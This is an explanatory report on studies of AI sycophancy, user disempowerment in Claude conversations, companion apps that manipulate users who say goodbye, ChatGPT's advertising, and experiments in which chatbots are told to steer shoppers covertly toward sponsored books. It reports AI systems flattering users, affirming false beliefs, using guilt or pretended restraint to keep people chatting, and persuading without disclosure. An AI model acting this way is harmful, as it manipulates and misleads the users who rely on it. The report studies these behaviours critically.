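The experiments on people should go out of date more slowly, because they test how people react to agreement, not how often a particular model agrees. Cheng and colleagues ran three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post that the forum had condemned, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum.

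In the third study, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat some participants' conduct as reasonable and others' as unreasonable. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

Afterwards, participants used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how the flattered group differed from the other.

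| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effect was smaller when people discussed their own lives, as one would expect, since they knew more about the dispute than the chatbot did. A warm tone did not change these judgements. Participants trusted a reply more when the researchers said a person had written it, but it influenced them no more than the same reply labelled as AI. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the flattering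 one.

People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. They trusted the chatbot's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more. Some called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". According to the earlier version of the paper, they did so about as often as people who had talked to the critical one, which suggests that many did not recognise the flattery.

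The comparison has a serious flaw, though, because the alternative to the flattering chatbot was one that told people they were wrong. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism that made people doubt themselves or annoyed them into giving low ratings. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct. The experiments also measured what people intended after one conversation, not whether they later apologised or came back to the chatbot.

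### Whether people prefer flattery to neutral advice

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to build and compare a flattering chatbot, a challenging one and a neutral one. To make the neutral one, they ran each reply through the model again to remove any validating language. In one study, 500 people talked briefly to each of the three chatbots, which were unlabelled, and chose the one they would most want to continue with.

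Participants chose the flattering chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third it would have received in an even split. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice, so many of them may have known they were choosing comfort, which makes the preference harder to dismiss as a mistake. Nearly half the participants, after trying all three chatbots, preferred one that did not flatter them.

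The same team found less harm than Cheng and colleagues when it used a neutral conversation as the comparison. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results can be true. But this result strengthens the suspicion that the critical chatbot produced part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

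Users may not reward flattery beyond the usual level either. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" version and two deliberately sycophantic ones in everyday tasks. On five-point scales, participants gave the ordinary assistant 4.26 for trust and 4.41 for satisfaction, and the objective version 3.73 and 3.76. The ordinary assistant also averaged higher than both sycophantic versions. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people liked a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the normal one.

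However, the ordinary assistant in that comparison was already quite sycophantic. If its users are typical, a company that follows its users' ratings has little reason to add flattery and a clear reason to keep the existing flattery.

### What happens when users know about the flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people discount flattery when they are warned about it. All 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with a flattering version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner throughout the chat. The first banner identified the chatbot as AI. The second also warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added a sentence to that warning about harm to relationships and well-being.

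The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The warning about agreement lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 standard deviations, trust in its competence by 0.11 and the stated likelihood of returning by 0.15. These changes are small. With a difference of 0.15, about 56% of the people who saw no warning would score above the average person who saw one.

So visible flattery does reduce trust in a company somewhat. But neither warning reliably changed how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the margin of error for feeling in the right extended to about 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. Still, the warnings seem to have affected people's opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of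 themselves.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The warnings did not make people feel less understood or cared for, and those feelings may be what persuades them. People may also accept that flattery works on others while doubting that it works on them.

This complicates any policy that depends on disclosure, because people who see a label trust the assistant a little less but may still follow its advice. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues that found that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens, so without a label they may miss it entirely.

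### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In experiments, researchers choose the subject of a conversation and often the chatbot's attitude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 to find out how often an assistant puts a user's own judgement at risk.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife. Or she might keep her own view but submit a public comment, drafted by the assistant, that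 misstates it. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars after getting GPS, does not count by itself, and neither does deferring to an expert.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation has one of these effects. They looked for three signs:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant confirms a doubtful belief or makes something up.
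- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user asks the assistant to decide what is right or what kind of person someone is.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or messages that ought to reflect their own values.

One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each sign. The grades were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts moderate and severe as agreement, so the rates below are rough.

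Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases a day. The other two kinds each appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but more than one in 10,000.

Milder cases were much more common in some subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use.

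Claude tended to agree emphatically with false beliefs users already held, such as that relatives or colleagues were conspiring against them, and users built on its agreement. It seldom invented the beliefs itself. In the conversations with action distortion potential, people asked what to do and say, then accepted complete scripts for messages to partners and relatives. They also often handed over career and financial decisions.

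Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot explain the whole increase.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it is only weak evidence that Claude itself was getting worse. The increase was gradual, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer obvious errors, fewer people press thumbs-down to complain about them, and personal conversations become a larger share of the remaining feedback.

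Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three signs and across subjects. Most people never rate anything, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. But if users had noticed these behaviours and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

Companies do not have to train directly on such ratings, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting the top-scoring replies neither raised nor lowered the proportion of disempowering ones by much. The model was less biased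 than raw thumbs, but it did not correct the problem either. (Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.)

### Why a rating cannot show later regret

A thumbs-up records how a person feels when they press the button. Whether they later regret the advice depends on what happens next and whether they ever find out it was bad.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask an assistant for help with a difficult message to a relative. One version of the assistant writes the whole message, and 800 people give it a thumbs-up, but a month later 300 of them wish they had written it themselves. Another version first asks what they want to say. Some people find this tiresome, so only 700 give it a thumbs-up, but just 50 of them have regrets a month later. The first version gets higher ratings, even though the second has more users who are still satisfied after a month, 650 compared with 500. The ratings don't measure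 later regret.

Sharma and colleagues could see a little of what happened later, because some people returned to the same conversation to report it. They found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of the December conversations. Typically, the user had sent a message that Claude drafted, then wrote something like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Among the rated conversations, those with such signs received far fewer thumbs-up than average, but those with only the potential for such actions received more than average.

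Part of that contrast follows from the definition, since expressing regret was one of the signs. The contrast still shows that people can approve at first and then feel regret once they see the result.

By contrast, conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief received more thumbs-up than average. The researchers found signs of this in 0.048% of the December conversations. Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of the belief, and most of the users in this group still held it. Ratings are therefore least useful when users don't realize that advice has misled them.

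All these figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers could not see regret that people felt but never typed, or typed in a different conversation. Asking people again a month later would catch some of it, but would miss those who never discover they were misled.

### Three weeks with a flattering adviser

Longer trials can show whether the appeal of flattery fades. In their largest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to the flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which the person's plan was questionable, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because agreement could do the most damage there.

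Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering version. That counts against the defence, raised earlier for OpenAI's return rates, that users would soon have tired of the praise. It is not decisive, because the researchers paid participants to come back and could not measure whether they would have returned unpaid.

By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than it was for people with the neutral chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points against 5.70. Both differences are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

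After three weeks of agreement from the chatbot, people in the flattering group did not spend less time with others, their emotional well-being was no worse, and they had not become less intellectually humble. But they reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so an assistant that remembers its users might have a larger effect.

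Other long trials have found neither great harm nor much benefit. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no discernible long-term benefits to well-being. The four-week ChatGPT trial that Hill and Valentino-DeVries described linked heavy use with worse outcomes, but OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that a more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than a neutral voice or text.

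### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Flattery makes people want to come back. Some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, also try to stop users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these chatbots do when a user says goodbye. Many of the apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they can earn more from longer sessions.

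The researchers audited six apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The proportion ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support mental health, did this in none of its 200 replies. That suggests the behaviour is avoidable, though the audit cannot show whether the other companies designed it, trained it in by accident or knew about it.

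Next, 1,161 adults each talked to an experimental companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
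|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | n/a | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Pretence of physically holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

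(In another 3% of manipulative replies, the chatbot ignored the goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100%, probably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

Every tactic kept people chatting longer. The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, which is so large partly because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost nothing afterwards. The most effective reply added less than a minute and a half.

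De Freitas and colleagues measured enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger, and found that only curiosity and anger helped explain the extra engagement. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they replied politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

The backlash depended on the tactic. Pleading, demanding an answer and pretending to restrain the user made people more inclined to quit and to criticise the app to others. Hinting at one more thing to say had neither effect, although it kept people longest. Participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so in the earlier calculation of when steering is profitable, this is a case where users have some idea of what the app is doing but few of them leave.

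The participants knew they were in a study, and those behind the backlash figures had only read about a fictional app. Someone who sees the same hint every evening for a month might well get tired of it, but the experiments did not measure that, or whether anyone deleted a real app.

### How far this applies to assistants that give advice

De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps because they differ from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. People treat a companion as someone they owe a goodbye, yet users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of the conversations in the three sets of chat records that the researchers checked. Guilt also requires a character who could be hurt, so a budgeting assistant that begged its user not to go would probably seem broken.

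Appeals to curiosity depend much less on a relationship with the user. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, hinting at one more thing to say worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. An advisory assistant could do the same by ending an answer about mortgages with an offer to reveal a mistake that most borrowers make. Users would find this harder to judge than a companion's plea, because the extra information might be useful. Companies that sell advertising have a stronger incentive to do this than companies that rely on subscriptions, which gain little from one more minute of chat.

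Dependence may not need an emotional relationship either. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab report that few conversations with ChatGPT contained signs of emotional engagement. In their trial, personal conversations were associated with lower emotional dependence at moderate levels of use, while non-personal ones tended to increase it, especially among heavy users. The result is surprising and needs repeating, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. But it does not support the idea that people can avoid dependence by sticking to practical questions.

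The findings on flattery probably apply best to decisions in which people have something to defend. In an interpersonal conflict, people's image of themselves as decent is at stake, which makes agreement especially welcome. Self-image matters little in choosing between two savings accounts and more in defending a large purchase to a spouse or holding on to a losing investment. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* also cites work by Li and colleagues in which sycophantic replies significantly shifted the choices people made with an AI's help, so the effect is not limited to interpersonal conflicts.

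Financial advice may be worse in one respect, because an investor whose assistant has praised a poor choice of fund may hear no objection from anyone. In a personal dispute, someone who wrongly refuses to apologise will often hear objections from the other person.

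## Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI had no advertisers in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter people. Since February 2026 it has shown ads to people who use ChatGPT free or on a low-cost plan, and it now has tens of thousands of advertisers. OpenAI promises that the ads do not affect the answers. That promise addresses the most obvious conflict of interest in advertising, but OpenAI still has reasons to steer people towards the kinds of conversation in which ads sell.

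### How the business grew

OpenAI published its advertising principles in January 2026 and began testing ads in the United States on 9 February. It restated the principles that day in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026): ads should help pay for wide access and be useful to people making decisions, answers should stay independent of ads, conversations should stay private from advertisers, and users should control what they see.

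In March OpenAI announced ad pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May it opened a self-service tool for buying ads, described in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (OpenAI, 2026), and small businesses soon became a significant part of its ad business. By 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) put the total at more than 40 countries on 31 August, and *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026) put it at 63 by 24 September.

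The August announcement also gave the first large revenue figure, an annualised run rate of $1 billion, which Axios (2026) reported too. A run rate scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year. In early December the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the rate had reached $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and jumped after Cyber Monday, 30 November, when shops compete hard for online ads.

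The $3 billion figure therefore appears to be extrapolated from a shopping spike, perhaps Cyber Monday alone. OpenAI declined to tell *Fortune* how it calculates its company-wide run rate, and Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that such figures can be based on a single day. If this one is, OpenAI earned about $8.2 million from ads on Cyber Monday, compared with about $5.5 million on an ordinary day in November. Ordinary-day revenue is the better guide to the size of the business.

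The sources for the jump are also imperfect. EconoTimes says that ads had reached 89 countries in August, about twice OpenAI's own count. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business report from 虎嗅网, also describes a rise from $2 billion to $3 billion, but *Fortune* quoted only a spokesperson's remark that advertising was "scaling rapidly". Forlini puts OpenAI's total run rate at roughly $50 billion, so ads bring in about 4% of revenue at the ordinary pace and 6% at the holiday pace.

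OpenAI projected $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year*. The company will probably fall far short of its 2026 projection. If its annualized ad revenue rose steadily to $1 billion in August and $2 billion in November, then stayed at $3 billion throughout December, ads would earn only about $0.9 billion in 2026.

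The 2030 projection of about $100 billion assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 per user per year. At the November pace, with more than a billion weekly users, OpenAI earns at most $2 per user per year from ads. The media-buying company WPP Media expects generative AI ad revenue across all companies to reach $100 billion by 2030, Axios reports, so OpenAI would need the entire market to meet the projection. To come close, it would have to show more ads, charge more for each one, or host more conversations in which people want to buy something.

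### How an ad reaches a conversation

OpenAI shows ads to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. It does not show ads on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Education plans, or to users who have said they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. People on the Free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers with a "sponsored" label. Each has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link, according to OpenAI's help page on ads.

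ChatGPT advertisers describe the conversations they want to reach in up to 280 characters (*LLM Ads Explained*, 2026), whereas search advertisers usually bid on keywords. A custom language model then uses several turns of conversation to interpret what the user wants, runs an auction and serves the ad (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. Depending on the country and the user's settings, the system may also use past chats and earlier responses to ads.

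*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes the auction as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the usual version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $3 per click with a relevance score of 0.8, and a cookware shop bids $4 with a score of 0.5. The meal-kit company wins, 2.4 to 2.0, and pays $2.50 per click (2.0/0.8). The weighting gives users some protection, because a rich advertiser cannot easily outbid a much better match. In July OpenAI began testing placements that show several advertisers at once, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*.

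OpenAI originally charged for ads by the number of times they appeared, whether or not anyone read them. By August, advertisers in most campaigns either paid per click or used bidding aimed at an outcome such as a sale. This gives OpenAI more reason to care what users do after an ad appears, because it earns nothing from a pay-per-click ad until someone clicks.

Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and OpenAI says they never see chats, memories or personal details. Many also install OpenAI's Pixel, code on their own websites that helps measure what visitors do after clicking. The click itself can also reveal something about a visitor. For example, a lender that asked to show ads alongside conversations about paying off credit cards can guess why the visitor has arrived.

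During the test, OpenAI barred ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Its examples did not include personal finance, although ChatGPT has a finance feature on plans that carry ads. The company said it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature", so these limits may change.

### What the independence promise covers

OpenAI wrote in February that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that it keeps answers visually separate from ads. These commitments apply more to some of the three ways the company could gain from advertising than to others.

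| What OpenAI could do for ad revenue | Does the promise forbid it? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Change an answer to suit an advertiser | Yes | Only statistically, by comparing many answers |
| Place an ad beside an answer | No, but the ad needs a label and its own space | The label and the position, directly |
| Draw more commercial conversations into ChatGPT | Not explicitly | Little, without the company's own data |

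The last row describes something that could happen even if all of ChatGPT's answers were impartial. OpenAI might build better shopping tools, or ChatGPT might end advice about frying fish with an offer to compare pans. Either could be helpful, but the company would earn more from a person who asks which pan to buy than from one who learns to cook with the pan they have.

OpenAI's wording does not clearly rule out testing two versions of ChatGPT and releasing the one that earns more from ads. Advertising would then shape every answer, even if no advertiser influenced a particular one. The August announcement says that "advertising", rather than "ads", does not influence answers, and the broader word could exclude this practice. No evidence suggests that OpenAI selects models this way. However, it tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and each visit is now also a chance to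 show an ad.

AI Beat (2026) describes an outside analysis of the traffic between ChatGPT and a browser, which found that ads arrive in the same stream as the answer's text but as distinct units. This supports OpenAI's account that it displays ads separately from answers, but it can't show whether anything inclined the model to favour an advertiser in the answer.

To establish that, an auditor would need to know what ChatGPT would have said without the advertising. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as exactly this difference:

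influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c).

Here P is the probability that the assistant recommends product x to a user with preferences u in context c. The first term is that probability when the company intervenes commercially, written do(π), and the second is when it does not, written do(∅). If a phone appears in 25% of answers with the intervention and would appear in 20% without it, the influence is 5 percentage points.

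OpenAI could measure both terms by switching the intervention off for a random group of users. An outsider can observe only the first and has to estimate the second by comparing plans with and without ads, or answers before and after a campaign starts. Those groups also differ in other ways, such as the model used. Even without those differences, an auditor would need about 1,100 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% at the usual level of statistical significance. A university could collect that many answers, but it would be impractical for a shopper.

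In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. This suggests that the ads don't annoy users much, but it is little evidence of whether users are being steered, since people who don't notice steering keep trusting the assistant.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits and gives researchers access to data. This may soon give European regulators a better view of OpenAI's business. If the audits and data access extend to the tests that OpenAI uses to choose between models, outsiders could inspect those tests, which they cannot do now.

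### An audit of product recommendations

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed outside study so far, examined what chatbots recommend and how they phrase it. The researchers collected 117 short questions about physical products that people had typed into chatbots. They asked each question three times on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the versions of both that software developers use, and Google Search, which sometimes places an AI-written summary called an AI Overview above its results, and received 1,536 responses.

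The comparison of tone uses only what consumers would see, which was 836 responses, of which 700 recommended a product or brand.

| Share of answers recommending a product or brand | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best, overall or in its category | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asks the user a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

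The first-person figures in the first row describe how ChatGPT phrases a recommendation. They do not show which product it favours or whether anyone paid for the recommendation, so the audit is not evidence that OpenAI has started selling recommendations. The researchers did not compare products that advertise with products that don't, and they used logged-out sessions, whereas ChatGPT's ads go to logged-in users. An advertising business does not by itself produce this style, since Google has sold ads around search results for decades and its two products rarely used the first person.

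ChatGPT's product choices also seem too erratic to reflect a simple paid preference. When the researchers repeated a question to ChatGPT, an average of 18% of the distinct products named across the two answers appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These figures underestimate the overlap because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. A small bias could still go undetected amid this much variation, which is one reason auditors need large samples.

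The audit raises a different concern, which is that ChatGPT often says "my pick is this one" about a choice that changes when someone asks again. A friend who says this has usually made up their mind. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research suggesting that humanlike, conversational design can increase trust and the intention to buy. If so, ChatGPT's phrasing may lead people to trust its recommendations more than they should, whether or not a sponsor is involved.

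They also cite two figures that show why OpenAI might want more of these conversations. Requests for product and service recommendations made up only about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025, but ads are most likely to appear in response to product queries, where they turned up in 10% to 14% of sessions. Raising the share of such requests from 2% to 3% would give OpenAI 50% more of its most valuable conversations, even if ads appeared in them no more often.

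### Free access and its price

At Davos in January, Friar defended the ads by saying that OpenAI's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026). This is a serious argument, because roughly nine in ten users pay nothing. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and, by 虎嗅网's account, just over 100 million paying ones. A student who cannot afford a subscription may well prefer a capable assistant with ads under its answers to a weaker one without ads. The ads can also be useful, since people who ask about meal kits sometimes want to buy one.

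Ads currently pay for only a little of that access, though. Forlini and 虎嗅网 both cite figures showing that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, while its ad business is running at $2 billion a year. Investors and paying customers cover most of the cost of free use. The argument that ads fund free access is therefore mainly about what advertising might pay for later, when it would be a much larger part of the company and harder to give up.

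Critics worry about that later stage. One is Daniel Barcay, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of attention-driven technology. *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster* (Barcay, 2025), written before the launch, imagines a young woman who asks a chatbot how to impress at a job interview and is told to start with her clothes. The advice is sensible, but if fashion retailers spend more on ads than career counsellors do, she can't know why the chatbot put clothes first.

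Barcay expected companies to weave ads into the conversation, but so far OpenAI has not done so. His stronger argument is that a model rewarded for ad revenue could learn to play on people's insecurities without any engineer designing it to. ChatGPT's unplanned flattery in April 2025 makes this plausible. But it would happen only if OpenAI used ad revenue as a reward signal or to decide which versions to release, and there is no sign that it has.

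OpenAI appears to be under commercial pressure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI wants its staff to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of adding users. The company also said in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually describes an ad that resembles the material around it, which would be in tension with a promise of clear separation. The phrase could also mean something harmless, such as letting a customer open a chat with a shop.

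### What other companies promise

Anthropic has ruled out advertising in Claude. According to Qiu and Mei's summary of its pledge, users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence the answers, and Claude will not include third-party product placements that users did not ask for. While it lasts, the pledge removes all three advertising incentives, including the one that OpenAI's promise does not address. Anthropic could withdraw the pledge, although it could not hide sponsored links from users. The pledge concerns other companies' products, so it does not obviously prevent Claude from recommending one of Anthropic's own paid plans.

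Qiu and Mei compared the official policies of the main providers as of May 2026:

| Assistant | Policy |
|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Ads from existing search and shopping campaigns can appear above or below the overview and, in some markets, inside it |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but Meta may use conversations to personalise ads on its other services |
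| Perplexity | Users can buy products directly, and advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products |
| Claude | No ads |

No official documentation was found of paid ads in the Gemini app, Grok or DeepSeek. *LLM Ads Explained*, a personal guide and weaker source, reports that by August Google was also placing ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, and Perplexity had abandoned advertising.

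Meta's policy shows that where ads appear can reveal little about how a company profits from its assistant. A person could use Meta AI for a year without seeing a sponsored answer, while Meta uses their questions about prams and cots to choose the ads they see on Instagram. Meta can profit from this without biasing the assistant's answers, because it benefits when people tell the assistant more about what they want.

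### Whether subscriptions remove the incentive to build reliance

Charging users directly is cleaner than advertising in one respect. A subscription usually costs the same however much someone uses it, so an extra conversation about pans earns the company nothing and adds to its computing costs. On an ad-supported plan, the same conversation might bring in a click.

A company that depends on subscriptions still has a strong reason to make people feel they cannot do without the assistant. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 20 months. If only 4% cancel, it lasts 25 months, and the average income from each subscriber rises by a quarter. Better advice might reduce cancellations, but so might years of stored files, a comforting manner, or users slowly losing confidence in doing their own budgets.

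OpenAI's history supports this. The flattering update came more than nine months before the first ad, when users' payments were a main source of ChatGPT's income, and OpenAI later brought GPT-4o back because subscribers protested. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), published weeks before the ads began, OpenAI's chief financial officer describes people who "folded ChatGPT into their lives" and use it to manage budgets, make sense of symptoms and work through complex decisions. She presents this as evidence of the product's value, and it may be, but people who rely on ChatGPT in this way would also find a subscription hard to cancel.

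Advertising and subscriptions overlap as sources of income in ChatGPT. Go subscribers pay and still see ads. Free users who dislike the ads can switch them off and accept fewer messages, or upgrade to Plus. The more they rely on ChatGPT, the more reason they have to upgrade, and if they stay on the free plan, they bring in more ad revenue.

Paying for a plan without ads removes the advertiser's interest in the conversation, which helps when users are deciding what to buy. It protects them less when they are deciding whether they still need the assistant, because the company earns money from their subscription.

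## Experiments in which a shopping assistant favours a sponsor

Outsiders cannot see what ChatGPT would have said without advertising, so researchers have built their own shopping assistants and told some of them to favour a sponsor. Because the researchers wrote the instructions, their results show how well steering users could work and how readily models follow such instructions, but not that any company's product steers its users.

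### Choosing an e-book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers in the United States chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, expecting to receive the one they picked. The system randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore as good as the rest on average, and people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

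One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. Four other groups talked to a chatbot that offered five books at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five models released in 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Score for spotting sponsored books |
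|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 33% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 38% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 38% | 9.5% |

(The score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

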